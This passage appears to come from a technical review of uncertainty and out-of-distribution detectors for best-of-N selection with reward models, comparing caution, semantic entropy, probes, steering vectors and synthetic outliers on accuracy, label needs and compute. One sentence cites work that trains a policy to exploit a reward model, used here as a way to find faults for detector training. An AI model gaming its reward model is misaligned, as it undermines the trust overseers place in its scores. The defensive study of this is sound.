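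The weight on the uncertainty score may not transfer either. With the earlier weights of 0.2 for the reward and 0.8 for the uncertainty score, best-of-512 on the combined score picks a response whose reward is about 0.7 standard deviations above average, assuming the two are independent and equally spread among the candidates for a prompt. If the uncertainty scores for each prompt on a new benchmark are only a third as spread out, and the rewards are as spread out as before, the selected response's reward is about 1.8 standard deviations above average. That is about what best-of-18 on the reward alone would give. The same weights now give the reward model much more influence, which could be part of why adding the reward halved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

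Yu and colleagues note that the penalty needs more weight where the reward model is less reliable. On both new benchmarks, dropping the reward entirely would have worked better. A developer without labels cannot tell this directly, because measuring the reward model's reliability on new prompts requires the correct answers.

Training on more varied prompts can make it harder to detect responses that are unusual for a particular kind of prompt. A predictor trained only on maths solutions may have a large error on a solution that ends in a word instead of a number. If it also trains on logic puzzles, where such endings are normal, its error on them will probably fall for all prompts, including maths problems. The predictor receives the prompt as well as the response, so it could in principle learn which ending suits which prompt, but whether it does so in practice needs to be tested.

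### Other detectors on unfamiliar questions

Phillips and colleagues trained small networks to predict a density over answers for each prompt, some on TriviaQA and some on MMLU, and tested each on the other set. The networks had to distinguish a language model's answer to a question from its answer to a different question. These are the AUROCs for the three language models they tried.

| Test questions | Language model | Network trained on the same set | Network trained on the other set |
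|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.984 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.980 | 0.751 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 0.945 | 0.780 |
| MMLU | Qwen3 4B | 0.960 | 0.777 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.942 | 0.793 |
| MMLU | Ministral 8B | 0.966 | 0.838 |

Phillips and colleagues say that this ability generalises strongly. The networks stayed far above chance, but the share of pairs they ranked in the wrong order rose from 2–6% to 16–25%. That is a large loss of accuracy for a filter that has to catch a few misplaced answers among thousands.

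The spread of the predicted density, which is used to flag when the model may be wrong, appeared to lose less. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell by 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU. But even a network trained on MMLU averaged only 0.64 there for these models, so the drop on MMLU was over a third of the score's margin above chance (0.5).

In the same experiment, Phillips and colleagues measured the spread of 32 answers sampled for each test question. This method doesn't train a network, so it needs training questions only to choose how to compress the embeddings. The spread predicted mistakes better than the transferred networks in all six comparisons, though once by only 0.001, so it was the safer choice for unfamiliar questions. Networks trained on the same set as the test questions had beaten it in three of the six.

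Du and colleagues report a much smaller loss for HaloScope. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.763 when they took the main directions of variation from TriviaQA answers and 0.786 when they took them from TruthfulQA answers, a difference that may be chance on such a small test set. But they still trained the final classifier on unlabelled TruthfulQA answers, using the TriviaQA directions only to give those answers provisional labels. A developer who has such answers can compute the directions from them, as the standard method does. Du and colleagues leave to future work the harder case of a classifier that has to judge a kind of question absent from its unlabelled data.

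The choice of training target may also affect how well a detector transfers. Kossen and colleagues found that their semantic entropy probes did better than correctness probes on new kinds of question. They argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, and so should be easier to read from its hidden states than truth, which depends on facts outside the model. If so, a detector trained without labels can have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. The evidence comes from four question sets, TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open. These differ in subject but all ask for facts, so moving between them is a smaller change than moving from school arithmetic to logic puzzles.

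### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A new prompt set normally changes the responses too, so transfer tests like these can't show which change hurts performance. In 2023, LeVine and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using translations into French, Spanish and German and an OpenAssistant DeBERTa reward model like the one in the caution experiments. Accuracy here is how often the model gave the higher score to the summary people preferred.

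| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with an adjustable probability. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected.

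Caution's target is a layer of a reward model, and caution could be easier to transfer if that model's output depends little on the prompt. If the features at that layer mostly reflect the response, the predictor's error on a tidy, complete solution should be similar whatever the question. The detector would then also be poor at detecting a solution to the wrong question. This is only a conjecture, because LeVine and colleagues measured the model's final scores, not its internal features.

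Small random changes to responses reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With large changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was even better than on unchanged responses. Small changes were also the hardest to detect. Best-of-N candidates all come from one policy answering one prompt, so many of the unusual ones may be only slightly unusual, which is where the reward model is most overconfident and a detector is weakest.

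Translation leaves the content of a text mostly unchanged, so these results provide little evidence about what happens when the problems become harder.

### When the typical answer is wrong

Suppose that on an easy problem 80% of the policy's responses are right and no wrong answer accounts for more than 5%. On a hard problem, 10% are right, 40% share one error, and the other 50% are split evenly among ten other wrong answers. The uncertainty score of an answer is again one minus the share of responses that give it.

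| Problem | Answer | Share of responses | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | 80% | 0.20 |
| Easy | Each wrong answer | at most 5% | at least 0.95 |
| Hard | Shared error | 40% | 0.60 |
| Hard | Right | 10% | 0.90 |
| Hard | Each other wrong answer | 5% | 0.95 |

On the easy problem, choosing the response with the lowest score is right nearly every time once there are enough samples. On the hard problem, it almost always returns the shared error, whereas a single random response would be right 10% of the time, so drawing more responses lowers accuracy.

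The AUROC does not show this failure. On the hard problem, a right response scores lower than the rare wrong ones, which make up five-ninths of the wrong responses. The AUROC for detecting wrong responses is therefore 0.56, slightly better than chance, even though best-of-N selection by the same score almost never picks a right response. The results differ because the AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while best-of-N depends only on which response is ranked first.

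The failure occurs when some wrong answer is more common than the right one. Low accuracy alone doesn't cause it. If 17% of responses are right and no wrong answer exceeds 5%, the right answer is still the most common, and it will also be the most common in a large enough sample. The failure is probably more frequent on hard problems, but it also depends on whether there is an easy mistake to make.

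On a benchmark that mixes the easy and the hard problem above, choosing the typical answer beats a random draw as long as fewer than two-thirds of the problems are hard. At two-thirds, both methods are right a third of the time. Choosing the typical answer can therefore raise average accuracy while lowering it on most of the problems.

This simple model predicts far worse results for caution's uncertainty score than Yu and colleagues measured. A single-response accuracy of 11.5% on MATH-500 would mean that 98% of the problems were of the hard kind, so choosing the typical answer would be right only 2% of the time. Choosing by the uncertainty score reached 11.9% accuracy at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model predicts about 10%, and the score reached 22.1%. The mismatch arises partly because real benchmarks are more varied than a mix of two kinds of problem. More fundamentally, caution's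 predictor was not trained on responses to the test problem, so it can't identify which answer is common there. It can detect only features that carry over from GSM8K, such as layout, length and style of reasoning.

The argument therefore applies most directly to agreement scores and to densities predicted for each prompt. Caution may fail in a corresponding way when the right solution to a hard problem needs a method that school maths never uses, because that solution could have a higher prediction error than a simple, wrong one.

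Difficulty alone does not predict the measured gains. At N = 512, selecting responses by the uncertainty score improved accuracy over a single response by at least 3.3 points on GSM8K, 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Because these are minimum gains, their true order could differ. But the score helped on BIG-Bench Hard, where most responses are wrong, so its usefulness does not depend on most responses being right.

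The evidence from agreement scores is also mixed. In the main experiments of Phillips and colleagues, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.804 on TriviaQA, where the models were right 53% to 70% of the time. The average fell to 0.663 on MMLU, where they were right 36% to 55% of the time. This drop fits the difficulty argument, but Phillips and colleagues instead point to the type of task, citing earlier work in which variation in meaning was more informative on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions.

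Their results for individual models allow a partial check, because the questions stay the same while accuracy varies. On TriviaQA, more accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the seven models. On MMLU, the correlation was −0.50. The most accurate model there, Qwen3 4B (54.5% correct), had an AUROC of 0.605, while the least accurate, Llama 3.2 3B (35.8% correct), had an AUROC of 0.701. Seven models are too few to establish either trend, but the results don't support a general rule that agreement becomes less informative as questions get harder for the model. Agreement can also be informative on questions that require reasoning, since self-consistency did well on GSM8K in the comparison described earlier.

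### Length as a confound

Harder problems usually need longer responses, and this can make a useless score look good. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Responses to the easy ones are 150 tokens long and right 80% of the time, while responses to the hard ones are 600 tokens long and right 20% of the time. Length would then look like a good uncertainty score if we compared every wrong response with every right one.

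- In 64% of pairs, the wrong response comes from a hard problem and the right one from an easy problem, so the wrong one is longer.
- In 32% of pairs, both come from the same kind of problem, so they tie and count as half.
- In the remaining 4%, the right response is longer.

The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. But all responses to a given problem have the same length, so the score can't help choose among them. A fair test for best-of-N compares right and wrong responses to the same problem, then averages over problems.

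An answer's length can also affect its mark. Kossen and colleagues marked short answers with an F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but the equally correct "The capital of France is Paris" scores only about 0.3. A detector that merely gives longer answers higher uncertainty scores would then appear to detect mistakes. Phillips and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Santilli, Golinski and colleagues for the finding that a language model acting as judge is less biased by length than the other common ways of marking, and they used such a judge themselves. Kossen and colleagues also used a language model to mark long answers.

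In maths, only the final answer counts, so extra words do no harm unless the response runs out of tokens. But caution's predictor was trained on responses of at most 500 tokens, and the new benchmarks allowed 1,024. If its score adds up the errors on all tokens, longer responses will tend to get higher scores. Even if it averages them, the training data contains no tokens from beyond the first 500 in a response.

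A preference for short responses can raise accuracy and then lower it as N grows. Suppose that on a set of hard problems 40% of responses are short and right 5% of the time, 40% are longer and right 20% of the time, and 20% reach the token limit and are always wrong. A random response is right 10% of the time. Excluding only the responses that reach the limit raises this to 12.5%, but always choosing the shortest lowers it to 5%. Weak selection for shortness mostly removes unfinished responses, while strong selection also removes the longer responses that are more often right. On MATH-500, accuracy with the uncertainty score peaked at 13.6% and was 11.9% at N = 512, which is consistent with this pattern, although the fall is small compared with the margins of error. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell by less than a point from its peak.

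### An experiment that separates subject from difficulty

Telling these explanations apart would require varying the subject and the difficulty independently, in both the training and test prompts.

1. Collect maths problems and logic puzzles. Sample 64 responses to each with the same policy and mark them against an answer key.
2. Form four groups: easy maths, hard maths, easy logic and hard logic. "Easy" could mean that 60% to 90% of the responses are right, and "hard" that 10% to 40% are. Match the two subjects on average accuracy and, as far as possible, on response length.
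3. Split each group into training and test problems. Train one predictor per group on the same number of unlabelled responses, with the same token limit and the same instruction about how to give the answer.
4. Test each predictor on all four groups, which gives 16 combinations, using new samples. Compare the uncertainty score alone, caution, the reward alone and a random draw.
5. Repeat the comparison after discarding every candidate that reached the token limit or has no readable answer. Add a baseline that selects the shortest of the remaining candidates.

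The answer key is used to sort the problems and mark the selected responses, but not to train the predictors. With 1,000 test problems per group, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Retraining a predictor can also change its accuracy by more than a percentage point, so each predictor needs several training runs.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
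| Each predictor does best on its own subject, at both levels of difficulty | The detector depends on familiar prompts |
| All four predictors do about equally well on any given test group | Caution is robust to the choice of prompts |
| Predictors trained on easy problems do badly on hard ones, but those trained on hard problems do well | Harder problems need unfamiliar kinds of solution |
| Every predictor does badly on hard problems, mainly where a wrong answer is the most common | The detector favours typical answers |
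| The gains disappear once every candidate has a readable answer | The detector was finding missing or unfinished answers |
| Choosing the shortest complete response does as well | The detector was mostly measuring length |

More than one of these could be true. For instance, the predictors might depend on familiar prompts within maths, and might also give no improvement on logic puzzles when every candidate has a readable answer.

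A smaller version needs only MATH, the existing dataset that MATH-500 comes from. Its problems are sorted by topic and into five levels of difficulty. One predictor could be trained on the easiest algebra problems and another on the hardest, and both tested on algebra at every level to show the effect of difficulty with the topic held fixed. Testing the same predictors on geometry problems that the policy solves equally often would show the effect of topic.

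## What do labelled data add, and what does each method cost?

The experiment above used an answer key to test a detector, but a developer could also use one to train a detector. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better the trained detector is than one that needs no labels, and on the resources each requires.

Building a detector requires someone to find prompts like the ones users will send. Labels require either an annotator's time or a reference answer and a model to compare responses with it. Training takes computation once, while scoring new responses takes computation for as long as the detector is in use.

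| Detector | Training prompts | New labels | One-off computation | Recurring computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | up to 5,000 | none | one response per prompt, then training a predictor | one predictor pass per response |
| Five reward models | those in the preference data | none after the first model | training four more reward models | four more reward-model passes per response |
| Semantic entropy | none | none | none | 32 answers and up to 1,024 comparisons per prompt |
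| Semantic entropy probe | 4,000 | none | 128,000 answers and up to 4.1 million comparisons | almost none |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 4,000 | none | 128,000 answers and their embeddings | almost none |
| Correctness probe | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 answers | almost none |

Yu and colleagues point out that prompts are often much cheaper than high-quality labelled data. Caution has a zero in the labels column, but that figure excludes the human comparisons used to train its reward model. Those comparisons are an extra labelling cost for a team that has only a policy, but not for one that already runs best-of-N with a reward model.

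The correctness probe, which is trained on answers marked right or wrong, needs one generated answer per training prompt, whereas the two label-free probes need 32 to measure how much the answers vary.

### What 4,000 labels bought

Phillips and colleagues compared how well these methods predict wrong answers from seven small models. The most useful comparison is between the correctness probe and the semantic entropy probe. Both are simple classifiers that take the model's hidden state on the prompt as input, but they have different training targets, so the gap in their AUROC estimates what the labels added. The table gives each method's average AUROC and standard deviation across the seven models.

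| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 32 answers | 0.804 ± 0.035 | 0.663 ± 0.040 |
| Correctness probe (labelled) | 0.771 ± 0.020 | 0.679 ± 0.019 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 ± 0.026 | 0.628 ± 0.029 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 0.708 ± 0.024 | 0.623 ± 0.025 |

Labels raised the probe's AUROC by an average of 0.012 on TriviaQA and 0.051 on MMLU. On TriviaQA, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.031 with Ministral 8B to a gain of 0.046 with Gemma 3 4B. The average gain there could be chance, since its standard error over seven models is about 0.009. On MMLU, labels improved the probe for every model, with gains from less than 0.01 to 0.10.

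One plausible reason for the difference is that labels mark the errors a model repeats, but a probe trained on semantic entropy learns to treat them as safe. Another possible reason is that the labelled probe detects the exam subjects in which a model does badly. That would help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but neither probe can rank the candidates for one prompt.

The labelled probe did not clearly beat sampling either. Semantic entropy, a sampling method that needs no training, did better than the probe for five of the seven models on TriviaQA and three on MMLU. The probe's main advantage over semantic entropy is that it does not need 32 samples.

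Semantic Self-Distillation, which predicts a density of answers for each prompt, used more labels than the table of costs suggests. For each model, Phillips and colleagues report the AUROC of the network design that scored highest, and computing an AUROC for detecting wrong answers requires correctness labels. For three models, they also report the average over 16 designs. The best designs scored 0.699, 0.737 and 0.748, compared with averages of 0.660, 0.712 and 0.721. Using labels to choose the design therefore raised AUROC by 0.025 to 0.039 over the average, at least twice what labels added to the simple probe on TriviaQA.

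A developer without labels could instead choose by fidelity, the rank correlation between the spread of answers the network predicts and the spread the model actually produces. Across models and designs, fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.65 with AUROC. Phillips and colleagues recommend checking fidelity before deployment. High fidelity means the network has learned to predict the spread, but the spread may still be unrelated to errors.

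The method also still needs some entailment comparisons, which reduces the computation it saves. It builds its training targets without them, but the developers choose which hidden layer to read by training probes on semantic entropy, which requires these comparisons.

### How performance grows with the number of labels

Unlabelled responses can make a small labelled set more useful. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for other question sets, and proceeds as follows.

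1. Run a question and its finished answer through the language model, adding the same learned vector v to the hidden state of every token at one layer.
2. Take the last token's embedding at the final layer, scale it to length 1, and call it r.
3. Keep two reference directions, μ_true and μ_false, and compute the probability that the answer is true as exp(κ μ_true·r) / [exp(κ μ_true·r) + exp(κ μ_false·r)], where κ sets how sharply the probability changes.
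4. Adjust v to make the known labels as probable as possible, updating the two directions along the way.
5. Give the unlabelled answers provisional labels, keep the 128 most confident, and train again on the larger set.

The language model's weights never change, and v has only about 4,000 numbers. The table shows AUROCs with Llama 3.1 8B. The first row is HaloScope, the earlier method that builds provisional labels from unlabelled answers alone.

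| Training data | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled only (HaloScope) | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| 32 or 64 labels | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| The same labels plus unlabelled answers | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Labels for every training answer | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

Adding unlabelled answers improved on the results from the small labelled set alone by 0.032 to 0.049. Labelling all the answers added a further 0.013 to 0.032. Park and colleagues varied the number of labels from 8 to 64 and found that 8 were too few, while 32 and 64 gave results close to those of full labelling.

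The gain from the first row to the second does not isolate the effect of labels, because HaloScope has no steering vector. Two results suggest that the vector matters at least as much as the labels. Without the vector, the same 32 or 64 labels gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.54, hardly better than chance. An ordinary classifier trained on the unsteered hidden states, with every answer labelled, reached only 0.782 on TruthfulQA, less than the steered method reached with 32 labels. With Qwen 2.5 7B, that fully labelled classifier scored 0.817 on TruthfulQA and HaloScope scored 0.813, so several hundred labels made almost no difference there.

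The saving in labels is also smaller than "32 instead of all" implies, because Park and colleagues used another 100 labelled answers for validation, or 132 in total. TruthfulQA has only about 800 questions, and they kept a quarter of those for testing. Labelling all the training answers would have taken about 500 labels plus the same 100 for validation, which is between four and five times as many as they used. The test set of about 200 questions is also too small to establish that the remaining gap of 0.013 is real.

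Step 5 can mislabel answers because it forces the provisional labels to contain the same share of false answers as the labelled set. If half of all answers are false, the share in a random set of 32 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A labelled set with 59% false answers would make the algorithm mark about 45 too many of 500 unlabelled answers as false. Keeping only the confident labels reduces this error. Of the 128 answers that the algorithm kept for TruthfulQA, 95% had the right label, as did 89% of those it kept for TriviaQA.

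Requiring high confidence in the provisional labels can also worsen detection. In the strictest setting, every provisional label for TriviaQA was correct, but the AUROC was 0.783, lower than the 0.808 from using no unlabelled answers. Perhaps the detector learns little about the hard answers from those that are easiest to label.

All of this concerns one answer per question. Park and colleagues did not test whether the steered score can rank several answers to the same question.

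Reward models seem to improve more slowly with extra labels. If the attainable gain from M comparisons grows as √(log M), as in the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it by only about 15%.

### What to train on the labels

A developer who has labels must next choose what information to give the detector. Hidden states require access to the model's internals, whereas text, token probabilities and repeated samples may be available from outside. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained one classifier on each of five kinds of information: the answer itself, its format, its full text, signals from generation and repeated sampling, and the prompt. They used another classifier to combine the five scores. To measure how much hidden states add, they then included a sixth score from a classifier trained on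 hidden states and recorded the change in AUROC.

One task was to recall the catalogue number of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique, where an error means a number that doesn't exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task | Model | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
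| Recall | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

On the recall task, hidden states raise the score by only 0.002 to 0.004, but it was already close to perfect without them. The gain is about 14% of the remaining distance to a perfect score on recall and 16% to 17% on multiple choice, so hidden states are roughly as useful on both tasks.

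The classifier could also have reached its near-perfect scores on recall by memorising which invented catalogue numbers the model tends to produce. With Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, and the same number could appear in both the training and the test data. Li and colleagues say that their data don't support an estimate of the classifier's performance on numbers it has never seen.

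Every classifier in this comparison, including those that took only text as input, learned from correctness labels. The result suggests that a team with labels but no access to the model's internals can still build a good detector. It does not show how much hidden states would add to a detector trained without labels.

### Synthetic outliers

A language model can also write examples of unusual text, so nobody has to label them by hand. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write such outliers. They then trained a smaller Llama 2 model to classify text as acceptable, unacceptable or out-of-distribution. For comparison, they trained the same Llama 2 model on real outliers from the same source as the test outliers. A developer would rarely have such data.

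Synthetic and real outliers both gave an AUROC of almost exactly 1 when the outliers were maths problems or programs and the familiar text was online comments or conversations about harmful topics. The harder tests used outliers from the same broad domain as the familiar text. The third column of the table gives the best of four scores from models trained without outliers.

| Familiar text | Outliers | No outliers in training | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
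|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Film-review sentences | 0.823 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Online comments | Machine-written hate speech | 0.687 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| One category of harm | Other categories, first pair | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.945 |
| One category of harm | Other categories, second pair | 0.590 | 0.744 | 0.864 |

Training on synthetic outliers always helped, but it fell further behind training on real ones when the outliers were more similar to the familiar text. In the third row, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar text, the detector accepted 56% of outliers after training on synthetic ones and 22% after training on real ones. Best-of-N candidates resemble one another even more than these texts do.

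Abbas and colleagues also tried the idea on a reward model. According to a public leaderboard, Starling-RM-7B-alpha picks the better response 98% of the time in chat but only 58% in reasoning tasks. Abbas and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and added a one-layer classifier to flag reasoning tasks. The classifier was right 94.8% of the time after training on synthetic examples and 95.2% after training on real ones.

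That is a useful warning when someone applies a reward model to the wrong kind of task. But detecting the wrong kind of task is much easier than finding an odd response among 64 answers to one prompt. The method also needed labels at an earlier stage. The leaderboard's labelled comparisons identified reasoning as the weak category, and the language model only supplied examples of it.

For best-of-N, a developer could ask a language model to edit ordinary responses by adding padding, removing the answer line or inserting random text in the middle. A detector trained on these would probably catch the same faults but might miss any that nobody had thought to include. Bukharin and colleagues train a policy to exploit a reward model. This adversarial search doesn't need a list of faults and could supply some of the missing examples.

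Synthetic data can also cover the prompt and response together. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) uses such data to detect harmful or disguised requests. Tint reports higher F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than earlier methods on three safety benchmarks, with the largest gain being 6.3 points, from 0.871 to 0.934. The improvement is evidence that a response helps identify the kind of prompt that produced it, which is a different task from judging whether the response is good.

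### Scoring 64 candidates

To compare the methods' recurring computation, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and 64 candidate responses of 200 tokens each. The policy has 3 billion parameters, and the reward model, caution's predictor and the model that judges entailment have half a billion each. A common approximation is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Generating the candidates takes about 77 trillion operations, whatever the scoring method.

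| Method | Reward-model passes | Predictor passes | Entailment comparisons | Operations for scoring (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 64 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Caution | 64 | 64 | 0 | 38 |
| Five reward models | 320 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| One reward model plus semantic entropy on 32 answers | 64 | 0 | up to 1,024 | up to 531 |

Caution adds 20% to the total compute of ordinary best-of-N, including generation, and five reward models add 80%. Yu and colleagues count two extra passes per response for caution, one through the predictor and one through the target. But the target is the first part of the reward model, which has to run anyway, so an implementation that saves the target's features needs only the extra pass through the predictor.

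Training caution's predictor takes a modest amount of compute under the same assumptions. Generating 5,000 responses takes 9,000 trillion operations, and extracting their features takes 1,500 trillion. Five rounds of training take about 22,500 trillion, if a training step takes three times as many operations as a forward pass. The total is about 33,000 trillion operations, roughly what ordinary best-of-64 uses for 340 prompts.

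Semantic entropy needs by far the most computation in the table, even though it takes its 32 answers from the existing candidates. The figure of 1,024 (32²) counts every ordered pair of answers. Comparing each new answer with just one member of each existing group reduces the number to 62 if all the answers agree and 992 if none do. For maths problems, a program can compare the final numbers with almost no computation, so only free text needs the heavier method. Semantic entropy also gives only one score per prompt, so the row includes a reward model to rank the candidates.

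The steering method of Park and colleagues trains only 4,000 numbers and could score each candidate, but the language model would have to process all 64 again with the vector added. If that model is the same 3-billion-parameter policy, this takes up to 77 trillion operations, twice as many as scoring with caution.

### When labels are the better purchase

To compare labels with computation, we use invented round prices of $2 for a quintillion (10^18) operations, $1 for a label from a person, and half a cent for a label from a model that compares the answer with a reference.

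At these prices, the 1,024 entailment comparisons cost about $0.001 per prompt. A labelled probe avoids them because it reads a hidden state that the policy has already computed. If this saves s per prompt and each label costs p, the savings over Q prompts cover the cost of Q × s / p labels. A million prompts would cover about 1,000 human labels or 200,000 model labels. For the 4,000 labels in the comparison by Phillips and colleagues, the savings would cover the cost after about 3.9 million prompts with human labels, or about 20,000 with model labels.

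This calculation assumes that the labelled probe is at least as accurate as semantic entropy. That was true on average on MMLU but not on TriviaQA, where switching to the probe would save money but lower AUROC by 0.033. The result also depends heavily on the length of the questions and answers. With 20-token questions and 10-token answers, the comparisons cost one-twelfth as much, and it takes about 49 million prompts to recover the cost of the human labels.

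The semantic entropy probe is a cheaper alternative to the labelled probe than sampling at every prompt. Like the labelled probe, it costs almost nothing to run, and generating and comparing the answers for its 4,000 training prompts would cost about $4. The labelled probe never becomes cheaper, however many prompts it is used on, so the only reason to buy labels is accuracy. On MMLU, $4,000 of human labels raised AUROC by 0.051, or roughly $780 for each 0.01. On TriviaQA, each 0.01 cost about $3,300. Labels from a model would cost $20 in total, so they are clearly worth buying on MMLU if reference answers already exist.

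Phillips and colleagues used Qwen3 8B as the judge and gave it the reference answer to each question. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its own answer, and it may make the same mistakes as the policy.

Preference labels also cost far more from people than from models. Human labels for the 46,000 prompts in the ensemble experiment by Coste and colleagues would cost $46,000 at the assumed price. They used a reward model instead, which would cost less than a dollar to run. However, that model was itself trained on human preferences, and its labels include any errors it makes.

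Far fewer labels are enough to check a detector that was trained without any. About 40 problems with known answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap between the reward model and caution's uncertainty score on BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512. On GSM8K, detecting caution's 9.6-point lead over the reward model would take about 160 problems, if exactly one of the two methods is right on a fifth of them. Confirming that caution beats the uncertainty score alone by 0.8 points would take about 6,000, even if the two methods differ on only 5% of problems. A developer can therefore find out with few labels whether to trust the reward model on a new kind of task, but tuning the penalty's weight precisely takes more labels than training the correctness probe did.
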